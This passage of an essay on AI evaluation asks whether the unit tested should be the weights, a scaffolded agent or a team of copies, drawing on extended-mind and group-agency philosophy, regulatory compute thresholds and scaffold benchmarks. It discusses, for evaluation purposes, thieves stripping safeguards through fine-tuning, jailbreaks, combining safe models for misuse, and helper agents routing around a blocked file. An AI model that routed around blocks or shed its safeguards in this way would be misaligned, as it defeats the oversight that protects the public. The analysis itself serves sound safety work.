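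Robert Rupert views tools as things a mind uses. He holds that cognition is *embedded*, meaning that it depends heavily on props in the environment but does not include them. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018), embedded cognition theorists differ from extended mind theorists only in denying that some of what we call the environment is literally part of the agent's mind.

Rupert has two main reasons. First, psychologists study a person who persists while tools come and go, and they would lose track of their subject if it grew or shrank whenever the person picked up or put down a tool. Second, human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, after people learn to pair one word with another, the old pair interferes when they try to learn a new partner for the first word, but it doesn't make the new pair any harder to record in a notebook.

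The first reason is ambiguous when applied to an AI agent. The weights seem to be the stable core because they persist while developers change the scaffold. But in a deployed agent, the memory file may last for years while the operator replaces the model every few months. By Rupert's standard, the file might then be the better candidate for the stable core.

Clark can answer the point about memory by calling interference a detail. Someone whose memory had no such quirk would still have beliefs, so the role that makes something a belief must be fairly general. But this reply is open to Mark Sprevak's objection that a role general enough to include strange minds includes far too much. Suppose a Martian is born with a library stored in its head and has not yet looked at most of it. If we count the library as part of the Martian's mind, by parity a person who has just picked up a book already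 believes everything in it.

Requiring reliance and endorsement would rule out the book. Sprevak answers that something inside the head could fail those conditions and still count as part of a mind, so under parity we can't demand them only of things outside it. He concludes that the problem is functionalism, the theory that mental states are whatever plays the right role, because the parity argument depends on it.

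This is a serious problem for an account of belief. The extreme conclusion is less absurd for capability testing, because an agent that can search a library may soon be able to do what the library explains, whether or not it "believes" the books yet. But the agent still has to find the right page, understand it and carry out the instructions, so testers need to run it with the library attached instead of assuming it can use everything there.

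### What is at the centre?

In later work, Clark uses parity mainly to guard against prejudice about location, and puts more weight on how inner and outer parts differ. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (2017) quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes in which the inner and outer contributions are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". So a notebook need not resemble a brain to be part of a mind, and it may be useful precisely because it doesn't forget as brains do. This weakens the objection about memory, but it also weakens the argument from parity, since showing that something resembles an inner part no longer establishes that it is part of the mind.

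Clark also came to say that human cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". Otto's mind may include the notebook, but his brain and body remain its core and its most active parts. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017) challenges this restriction and describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examine what should be at the centre of an AI agent, using a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions as Clark might. They put 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words, into a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the 20 paragraphs closest in meaning to it and pastes them into a prompt for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the prompt included these paragraphs.

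Smart and colleagues consider two difficulties with the view that the model and the database form an extended system, as Otto and his notebook do. The first is redundancy. The model already contained a good deal of information about Clark's philosophy, and when prompted to impersonate him it answered some questions nearly as well without the database. They reply that if Inga used a notebook just as Otto does, her use of it would count as extended even though she could have remembered the address. This seems right, provided the model actually uses what the app gives it.

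The second difficulty is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model never decides to consult the database. The app receives the question, fetches the paragraphs, calls the model and displays the answer. One could equally call the app the agent and the model one of its tools. Smart and colleagues therefore conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, although they note in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that the others don't all agree about how much it matters. They add that the difficulty goes away if a model itself chooses when to look something up.

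Agents in 2026 routinely make such choices, so they are better candidates than Digital Andy. An orchestrator that decides when to start a subagent, what to ask it and how to use the reply is plausibly the centre of an extended agent. But if a programmer wrote a scaffold that started 1,000 copies on a fixed schedule and pooled their answers, no single copy would be in Otto's position.

### The memory of a cockpit

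The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied systems of this second sort, in which the thinking has no obvious centre. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) uses the example of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner with two pilots.

An airliner slows down to land, and its wings can't hold it up at low speed unless the crew extends the flaps and slats, panels that change the wing's shape. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew deals with this in stages:

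1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while work is still light, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a display. It might be 121,600 pounds.
2. This pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds and places it where both pilots can see it. The card gives 227 knots as the minimum with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.
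3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those positions around the rim of an airspeed dial.
4. As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.

With the bugs in place, the pilots hardly need to remember these numbers, because they only have to see how close a needle is to a marker. Somebody who tested their memory for the numbers and found it poor might wrongly conclude that they couldn't land safely. Hutchins therefore attributes the memory to the cockpit, a system made up of two people, a booklet, two dials and some rules about who says what. This approach is called *distributed cognition*.

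The same reasoning applies to the database in the November Fermat run, which kept track of who was working on what so that no single context had to. It also suggests that testers should be careful about simplifying a scaffold. For example, an orange marker on the dial is about ten knots wide at its base, and pilots use that width to judge whether they are within five knots of the target speed. The engineers chose the width so that the marker would be easy to find without covering more than one large tick on the scale, and they never planned for pilots to use it this way. A tester who replaced the marker with a thinner one, thinking that only the tip mattered, would have removed part of the system without noticing.

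Hutchins points out that one advantage of studying a larger unit is that researchers can observe much of its information directly. In a cockpit, they can watch the speed cards and the markers on the airspeed indicator and listen to the pilots, but they can't look inside the pilots' heads. Similarly, testers can read the messages and database entries that copies exchange even if they can't interpret what happens inside the model.

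The cockpit also has checks that a team of copies may lack. Each pilot compares the bugs on both dials with the card, and either can compare the card with the weight display. But two copies of one model might misread the card in the same way.

A cockpit can remember its speeds without wanting anything, so distributed cognition doesn't by itself make a system an agent.

### Three copies take a vote

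Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of how a group can itself be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on the second in light of the first. A company can meet these conditions with accounts, plans and staff. The Fermat team arguably met them too, with its record of proved statements, list of 60 targets and ability to submit proofs.

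List would call a group an agent only if we can't explain what it does without attributing beliefs and goals to the group itself. His reasoning is the same as for gravity, which we take to be real because our best explanations require it. Cooperation alone isn't enough, so he says that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

A puzzle about voting, the *discursive dilemma*, shows why a group's views may differ from its members' views. Suppose three copies of a model decide together whether to release a hazardous laboratory procedure to someone who has asked for it. Under their rules, they release it if and only if the person works at an approved laboratory and the procedure is safe to share with such laboratories. The copies have read different documents and disagree.

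| | Approved laboratory? | Safe to share with one? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy B | yes | no | no |
| Copy C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each copy's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. The team can vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion, but then it releases the procedure even though two of its three members oppose doing so. Or it can vote on the conclusion alone and refuse, even though a majority rejects each possible reason for refusing.

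List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure has to work for every combination of consistent individual views, give each member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, looking only at the members' answers to that question. No such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of answers when the questions are linked as these are. To be consistent, a group has to relax at least one of these requirements, for example by letting its answer on one question depend on its answers to others. It can then hold a view that most of its members reject.

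With a third premise, the team can even do something that every member opposes. The request must now also have come from the person named in it, not from a hijacked account. Copy A rejects only the third premise, copy B only the second, and copy C only the first. Each copy would refuse the request, but each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a team that votes on the premises releases the procedure.

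Testing refusals one copy at a time would miss this problem. All three copies would pass, but the team would still fail, without any copy changing its answer or behaving badly. The person who wrote the voting rule, perhaps in a few lines of the scaffold, would have done more to cause the failure than anything in the weights.

The choice of rule also matters in less extreme cases. Suppose each copy judges each of the two original questions correctly 80% of the time, with errors independent across both questions and copies.

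| Who decides | Releases when both answers are really "yes" | Releases when the laboratory is approved but the procedure is unsafe to share |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 64% | 16% |
| Three copies voting on the conclusion | 70% | 7% |
| Three copies voting on the premises | 80% | 9% |

Here the team does better than one copy under either rule, but the rules balance helpfulness and caution differently. The assumption that the copies err independently is generous. If they always made the same errors, all three rows would show 64% and 16%, and there would be no dilemma, since it arises only when members disagree.

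List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware", with people and rules in place of chips. A team of copies is both kinds at once, because it is an organisation whose members are AI systems. List notes that he has no impossibility theorem to show that an AI system's agency is separate from its designers', because designers only cause what the system does. But the copies make up the team, and their views and the rule for combining them determine its decision, so the results about voting apply to them directly.

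"Group agent" may be just a grand name for individuals plus a decision rule. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on Michael Tomasello's research on how people came to synchronise their intentions, and asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist. A tester can leave that question open. Even if only the three copies are agents, the tester needs to know the decision rule as well as each copy's answer to predict whether the team will release the procedure.

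Similarly, it can be hard to hold anyone adequately responsible for harm that a group causes. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List would hold the company itself responsible, along with any individuals who knowingly carried out, authorised or designed what went wrong. In the three-premise case, no copy authorised the release, but whoever designed the vote might be responsible on List's view.

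### Parts, members and what to test

On both the extended mind and group agency accounts, an agent can be larger than one instance. An extended agent has one instance at its centre, and its subagents are *parts* of it, as the notebook is part of Otto. A group agent instead has *members*, which are agents with their own views, and a procedure turns those views into the group's.

Whose view prevails in a disagreement is a good clue to whether a team is one extended agent or a group. If the orchestrator can ignore any subagent and act on its own judgement, the team looks like an extension of the orchestrator. If a vote or a grader can overrule any instance, including the orchestrator, the team looks more like a group. Many teams will have features of both. In the November run, for example, the orchestrator assigned the work but the grader decided what counted as proved.

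The main test of an extended agent should run the central instance with its usual parts attached, long enough for them to make a difference. A tester can then remove, replace or tamper with parts. For instance, changing a line in the memory file would show whether the agent notices the change or acts on the altered line. Testing a subagent alone is useful for finding faults, but it reveals little about what the orchestrator can do with 50 of them.

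Testers need to test a group agent as a whole team, under the decision procedure it will use. If customers can change the procedure, testers should try several, since the same copies may refuse a request under one and comply under another. They should also test individual members, because a well-behaved majority can hide a member that would be dangerous alone. If thousands of copies merely serve separate customers, there may be no larger agent. Testers can then examine single copies, though they should still estimate the combined effects of all of them.

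We may not know in advance which of these descriptions fits, but *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate artificial systems that doesn't require us to know. The evaluation would measure *awareness*, which the paper defines, without reference to consciousness, as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of goals. It should suit the system's domain, measure several dimensions separately, work at different scales, and predict performance on tasks while also indicating more general abilities.

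The relevant requirement here is scale. We can learn little about what a swarm can do by testing single drones, but treating every collection of AI components as one agent may hide important differences. Metaphysicians have long asked when several things make up a single thing. Meertens and colleagues argue that evaluators don't have to answer this first, and should begin without assuming that either the individual or the collective is the right scale.

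We shouldn't expect to work out a swarm's abilities by adding up those of its members, as an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots shows. Researchers varied how precise the robots' information about box locations was, and whether the robots could only detect faults or also diagnose them. The swarm was not most efficient when the robots had the most precise location information and could also diagnose faults.

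A tester who starts out neutral still has to decide when to stop, because a team of 1,000 contains too many smaller teams to test them all. A practical approach would be to test one instance, one instance with its normal tools, and a team, then look more closely wherever the results differ sharply. Meertens and colleagues also say that an ability involves reliable success across varied conditions, so one impressive run by a large team wouldn't show that the team has the ability. This standard may be too strict for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker might need to succeed only once.

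### Would a causal account be enough?

An evaluator might reasonably ask why any of this philosophy is necessary. If the worry is that somebody will use an AI system to make a weapon, we need to know which arrangements of models, tools and people would make this likely. We can find out by adding and removing components and measuring the difference. It doesn't seem to matter whether a component is part of the agent or just something the agent uses.

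This is largely right for capability tests. Clark, Rupert, and Adams and Aizawa would all predict that Otto won't find the museum without his notebook. They disagree about how to describe the loss, and no experiment on Otto is likely to settle that. Meertens and colleagues likewise use a method that judges systems mainly by behaviour, because they don't want to assume in advance which internal mechanisms are necessary.

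A causal account still leaves evaluators with too many causes. The Fermat proof depended on the weights, the database and the 60 milestones, but also on Mathlib, the electricity supply and several centuries of mathematics. Evaluators have to decide which of these to vary and which to take for granted. The conditions of reliance and availability are useful rules of thumb. If ordinary customers will always have a tool available, a test that leaves it out will probably underestimate the system. This doesn't work for thieves, who can attach whatever they like to stolen weights. Evaluators then need to consider what the thieves could obtain, however unusual the combination.

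Descriptions in terms of agents are more useful when testers want to predict behaviour, especially in situations they haven't tried. Suppose a tester blocks one helper's access to a file, and another helper soon reaches it by a different route. A complete causal account would explain this episode by tracing the messages between the helpers. The tester can then block the second route to check whether the team as a whole is pursuing a goal that requires the file. If it is, we should expect it to find a third route, which we wouldn't expect if the helpers merely happened to try different things.

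## The weights as the unit

Developers and regulators have mostly attached their tests and thresholds to the weights. One reason is that weights stay the same until somebody trains them further, while conversations end and an operator may rewrite a scaffold every month. Another is that a developer can't recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, though it can withdraw a tool that turns out to make its agents dangerous.

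Every scaffold and every team of copies also depends on a set of weights, which is expensive to train but easy to copy. Only a few companies can train a leading model, whereas the other parts of the November Fermat team were fairly ordinary.

A copy of the weights doesn't necessarily include the model's safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as *classifiers* that screen each request before it reaches the model, and a thief can run the weights without them. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which a thief can remove by *fine-tuning*, or further training, often on a fairly small set of examples. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Controls on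 a hosting platform can still work after fine-tuning, but only while the model stays on that platform. Assessing the risk of theft therefore means considering what the model could do without any safeguards.

*Inference scaling* means getting better results by spending more computation each time a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if progress comes mainly from inference scaling, stolen weights will be worth less to a thief, because running the model at scale would cost much more than training it did. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, October 2025), a revised version, adds an exception, and for the most serious kinds of misuse it matters more than the original argument. Somebody who wants only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, doesn't need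 to run the model at scale. Such a thief can spend heavily on one problem, and inference scaling then increases the number of models that are good enough to be worth stealing.

### Capability relative to scaffolds and a budget

The same set of weights can have different levels of ability depending on how it is used. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a clear example. Its final network, choosing moves by itself, had an Elo rating of 3,055, roughly that of a human professional. When a search program called the same network thousands of times to look ahead, with no change to the weights, the rating was 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of the version with search.

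We can allow for this by defining the capability of weights as the best performance that anyone could reach with them, using a given set of scaffolds and a given inference budget:

**C(w; S, B) = the maximum of P(w, s), over every s in S with cost(w, s) ≤ B**

- *w* is the set of weights.
- *s* is one scaffold, including its prompts, its tools, the number of instances it runs and the way it organises them.
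- *S* is the set of scaffolds under consideration.
- *P(w, s)* is the chance that the weights complete the task in that scaffold.
- *cost(w, s)* is the cost of one attempt, and *B* is the most that anyone may spend on it.

For tasks without a clear pass or fail, *P* can be an average score or a rating. *C* is 3,055 if *S* contains only the Go network, and 5,185 if *S* also contains the search program and *B* is large enough to run it.

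A single scaffold can start 1,000 instances, so this definition already covers teams of copies. If a team of 1,000 could design a weapon and no single instance could, then the weights have that capability relative to any set of scaffolds that includes the team's and any budget large enough to run it. They lack the capability if the set leaves out that scaffold or the budget is too small.

Testers can't try every scaffold in *S*, so the best result they get is a lower bound on *C*. One scaffold that works reliably proves that the weights have reached a threshold, but failures with many others don't prove that they haven't, because an untried scaffold might work. For example, Anthropic's failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, before its agents changed platform, didn't prove that the weights were incapable of it.

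The lower bound holds for true success rates, but testers see only samples. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time in each of 50 scaffolds, and testers make 20 attempts with each. There is about an 89% chance that the model will succeed five or more times in at least one scaffold and so appear to reach 25%. Testers can correct for this by measuring the best scaffold again with fresh attempts.

The value of *C* is meaningless unless *S* and *B* are specified. If *S* contained every possible program, one of them would contain a finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and even the weakest model could "prove" the theorem by printing it. The 60 milestones that Anthropic gave its agents are a much milder case of the same problem. The budget also needs a limit, at least for tasks that a computer can check, because a program typing at random for an unlimited time would eventually produce a proof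 that Lean accepts.

A sensible choice depends on who will be running the weights:

| Who runs the weights | Scaffolds to include | Budget for one task |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer | those the product allows, with safeguards on | what customers usually pay |
| A criminal group with stolen weights | anything public, plus cheap fine-tuning, with safeguards off | perhaps $100,000 |
| A state with stolen weights | custom scaffolds, fine-tuning and large teams of copies | many millions of dollars |

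Fine-tuning changes *w*, so including it stretches the definition, but it belongs there because a thief can do it. A thief with no limit on training could overwrite the weights with a completely different model, so the tester has to cap the training budget as well.

The choices also need a date, because *C* for the same file may be higher in 2028 than in 2026 as people invent new scaffolds and computation gets cheaper. A developer that publishes weights is therefore taking a risk on scaffolds that don't exist yet, and it can't reverse the decision if it misjudges them.

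### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much the choice of unit can matter. Like the 5.1 versions, the two are "the same underlying model" (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports no difference between them except Mythos's looser safeguards.

In the formula, Fable's safeguards shrink *S* by blocking some of the ways a customer could use the model, but they don't change *w*. A Fable customer can therefore have less capability available than a Mythos customer, even though the weights are equally capable. A *jailbreak*, a way of getting past safeguards, gives a Fable customer back some of the blocked options, while someone who stole the weights file would get all of them.

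Outside testers ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Classifiers screened each prompt and blocked flagged ones from reaching the model. Testers could count a flagged prompt as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. The testing company Vals AI tried both on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when they counted as failures.

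Neither figure measures the capability of Fable's weights, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts questions the model never saw as wrong answers. Both could still be useful. A chemistry teacher choosing a product might want to know how often it will answer, and somebody estimating the danger of theft would want a third figure, measured with the classifiers off. The article objects that this figure would describe a version the public can't reach. That is true only as long as Anthropic keeps the weights file secure.

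Anthropic chooses the version that suits the question. It tested Mythos 5.1 for the weapons judgement and Fable 5.1 to measure what general users would get. There was also a "helpful-only" version with none of the safeguards. Because training produces the different versions, this one presumably has somewhat different weights. It is useful because it approximates what a thief could make by training the refusals out of the released weights.

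Testing Mythos instead of Fable removes one source of underestimation but leaves others. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, one of which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is some evidence that the model can't yet replace rare experts. But the teams had significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributes to its products and tools instead of the model. The low scores are therefore also a lower bound, since better software might raise them without any change to the weights.

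### Teams with more than one set of weights

The coding software in some of the June tests switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task and recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who didn't read the log would have credited the work of two sets of weights to one. Other teams mix models on purpose. For example, an orchestrator running on an expensive model might hand routine work to hundreds of instances of a cheap one from another company. If such a team reaches a threshold, the verdict doesn't apply to any single file of weights. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) had already shown that individually safe models can be harmful in combination, for instance when a strong model does the hard but harmless parts of a task and a weak one does the easy but malicious parts.

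Treating the other models as tools in the scaffold could save the definition, but it would give every model credit for the best model its scaffold can call. A toy model from 2019 would count as being as capable as the strongest model on the internet if it could pass the question on to that model.

We can avoid this by asking how much the new weights add. Let *O* be all the models that an attacker can already get. The added capability of *w* is:

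**A(w) = C(w and O together; S, B) − C(O alone; S, B)**

Suppose the models already available succeed at some dangerous task 20% of the time, the new model alone 30%, and a team using both 60%. The new weights then add 40 percentage points, which is more than the new model scores alone. Testing only the new model would not reveal this. The toy model, by contrast, adds nothing.

The amounts that each model adds to a team's capability don't have to sum to the total. If a team needs both an excellent planner and a model that never refuses, removing either might reduce its success rate to zero. Each model then adds the team's whole capability to what the other could do alone. A rule could reasonably apply to both, and there is no point in arguing about which model is the dangerous one.

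*O* keeps changing, which creates a practical difficulty. In March, a developer might publish weights that add almost nothing, and in June another company might publish the missing half of the team. The first developer can test its model with everything public at the time, but it can't test it with a model that nobody has released, so it can only leave a margin for what such a model might add.

### How the law defines a model

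The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A recruitment agent built on Claude is a system, and the Act's rules for high-risk uses apply to it. The model's provider must assess and reduce *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

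The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Its criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so the scaffold can matter even where the law regulates the model.

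The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a test for when changed weights count as a new model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. This threshold is workable for administrative purposes, but it has little to do with danger, because removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that much computation.

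A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives more detail on testing. Developers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match the way people will probably use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. To do this, they have to consider the systems they plan to build the model into and the known ways others have integrated similar models. As Ord notes, the Code also requires them to account for inference computation. These requirements partly guide the choice of *S* and *B*, but developers still have to pick the actual scaffolds and amounts of computation.

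California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in AI development, sets a higher threshold. It defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Its definition of "artificial intelligence model" is broad: a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs. That definition alone could cover a scaffolded agent as well as a set of weights, but the compute threshold ties "frontier model" to the weights, because writing a scaffold takes no training computation. The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

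New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It also covered models made from a frontier model by *distillation*, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one, so a small model can gain abilities that one would not expect from the amount of computation used to train it. Under that version of the Act, the legal status of the smaller model's weights depended partly on the larger model. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

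### What a training-compute threshold misses

Ansari points out that neither the EU threshold, nor a similar one in a since-revoked US executive order, nor the emerging British approach covers inference. Regulators chose training computation because it is easy to measure before a model's release and used to be a good predictor of ability. In the formula, it is a property of *w* alone, so it doesn't reflect any increase in *C* from a better scaffold or a larger budget. For this reason, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance.

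Ord illustrates the problem with a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform like a model trained on 10²⁷ FLOP. This follows from a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, equivalent to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training, and 2.8 tenfold increases from 10²⁴ is roughly 10²⁷.

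*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this argument on public benchmark results. The work came out of a fellowship with MIRI's governance team. MIRI is a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be much less effective if cheap inference could make permitted models dangerous.

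Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models with different amounts of training needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. According to the article, each tenfold cut in training requires 1.4 tenfold increases in inference, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 tenfold increases. The table shows what each rate would imply if it held over a wider range.

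| Exchange rate | Extra inference to replace 10 times the training | Extra inference to replace 1,000 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | about 19,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | about 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 times | about 3,000 times |

Ord's 10,000 is well within this range, so the two authors largely agree on the exchange rate but disagree about whether it holds all the way from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores in every period of model releases level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget. If a 10²⁴ model's scores level off early, no inference budget will raise them to those of a 10²⁷ model. Ord also acknowledges these plateaus, and the October version gives them as one reason to keep training thresholds.

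The effect also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger had nine times as much training. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller. On tau2-bench, a test of dealing with customers, the smaller model gained more. On harder problems, extra inference seems to be a poorer substitute for training, which is mildly reassuring, since making a new weapon is presumably hard.

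This is good evidence against the simple version of the worry, in which a small model thinks for longer, but weak evidence about teams of copies. Ruiloba Portilla measured tokens in ordinary benchmark runs and says that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, in which a system makes many attempts and keeps the best. A team of 1,000 that shares its results and checks them automatically differs even more from an ordinary benchmark run. The data are also sparse, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens that models can use before their performance levels off has grown.

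A single very expensive attempt matters more for some dangers than for others. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that costly inference will probably slow the widespread adoption of new models, but that this may not hold if one $100,000 query can do something a $100 query can't, such as solve an open research problem. The author isn't sure whether one can. The November Fermat run, with about $80,000 of output, suggests that such tasks exist, at least in mathematics.

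Regulators could try to add inference to the threshold. Ord warns that this would change the kind of rule it is, because the existing thresholds target "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Nobody can tell from a model's weights how much computation its users will spend. One compromise would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above 10²⁴ whose developers trained them to use long reasoning well. That would catch more of the relevant models but make the threshold less clear. Another option is to use training computation only to decide which models need testing, and to base the stricter duties on tests that allow a large amount of inference. Ord thinks EU law would allow thresholds based on capability but California's would not.

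Inference that developers use during training does count towards the EU threshold. A developer can have a model work on problems using a lot of compute, then train a new model to produce the same answers with much less. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by repeatedly training its network to match the moves that the network found with search. This moves the ability from the scaffold into the weights, where a training threshold is more likely to capture it. But Ord argues that the EU threshold brings oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing. Ansari cites legal work concluding that the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to inference. This gap matters for teams of copies because the developer has the weights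 first and usually has the most computers to run them on.

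## The scaffolded system as the unit

A model can't delete a database or send an email without a scaffold, which is a good reason to test the two together when predicting what an agent will do.

Every test of an agent uses some scaffold, so testers don't entirely have a choice about treating the scaffolded system as the unit. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that prompts, settings and the environment are "part of what is being measured". If a task doesn't mention where to save a file, but the grader checks only one place, a low score may show only that the agent guessed wrong. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a similar fault while comparing scaffolds. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR noticed because it read the transcripts of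 tasks on which one scaffold had done much worse than another, and if it had tested only one scaffold, it might have attributed the low scores to the model.

### Gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

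METR began measuring the elicitation gap on its own agent tasks in early 2024, using versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's further training raised scores more than METR's scaffold improvements did, so a better scaffold closes only part of the gap.

Later researchers put more effort into scaffolds. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models they tested and less on the others, and treated their results as reasonable lower bounds. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

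### Five models in three scaffolds

A gap like that could come from better tools, better prompts, more attempts or a better loop. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to isolate the loop. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and published the hypotheses before collecting data. Each of five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

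- **ReAct** is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, looks at the result and repeats.
- **Planner-actor-rater** gives one model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a complete plan without any tools. A fresh context then receives the plan and carries it out.

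Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder questions.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

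Opus had the largest gap, at 28 points, and no scaffold was best for every model. Gemini scored highest when it planned everything in advance, but Haiku, the smallest Claude model, scored lower that way than with the simple loop. Contrary to Starace's prediction, planner-then-executor did not do especially well on questions with attached documents.

ReAct also made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. When a tool call went wrong, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, against 57% and 51% for the other two. Perhaps the rater catches errors, or a written plan helps the system continue after a failed step, but we can't tell which from Starace's data.

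There are two reasons to be careful with the 28-point gap. First, ReAct had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so its scores reflect its tools as well as the loop. Second, the Claude scores leave out 314 runs, across both levels, that ended because of a fault involving Anthropic's web-fetching tool. If those runs count as failures, Opus's gap falls to 14 points. The fault tended to occur after the software had cleared old material from a full context, so the missing runs may have been on harder questions, and the true gap could well lie between 14 and 28 points.

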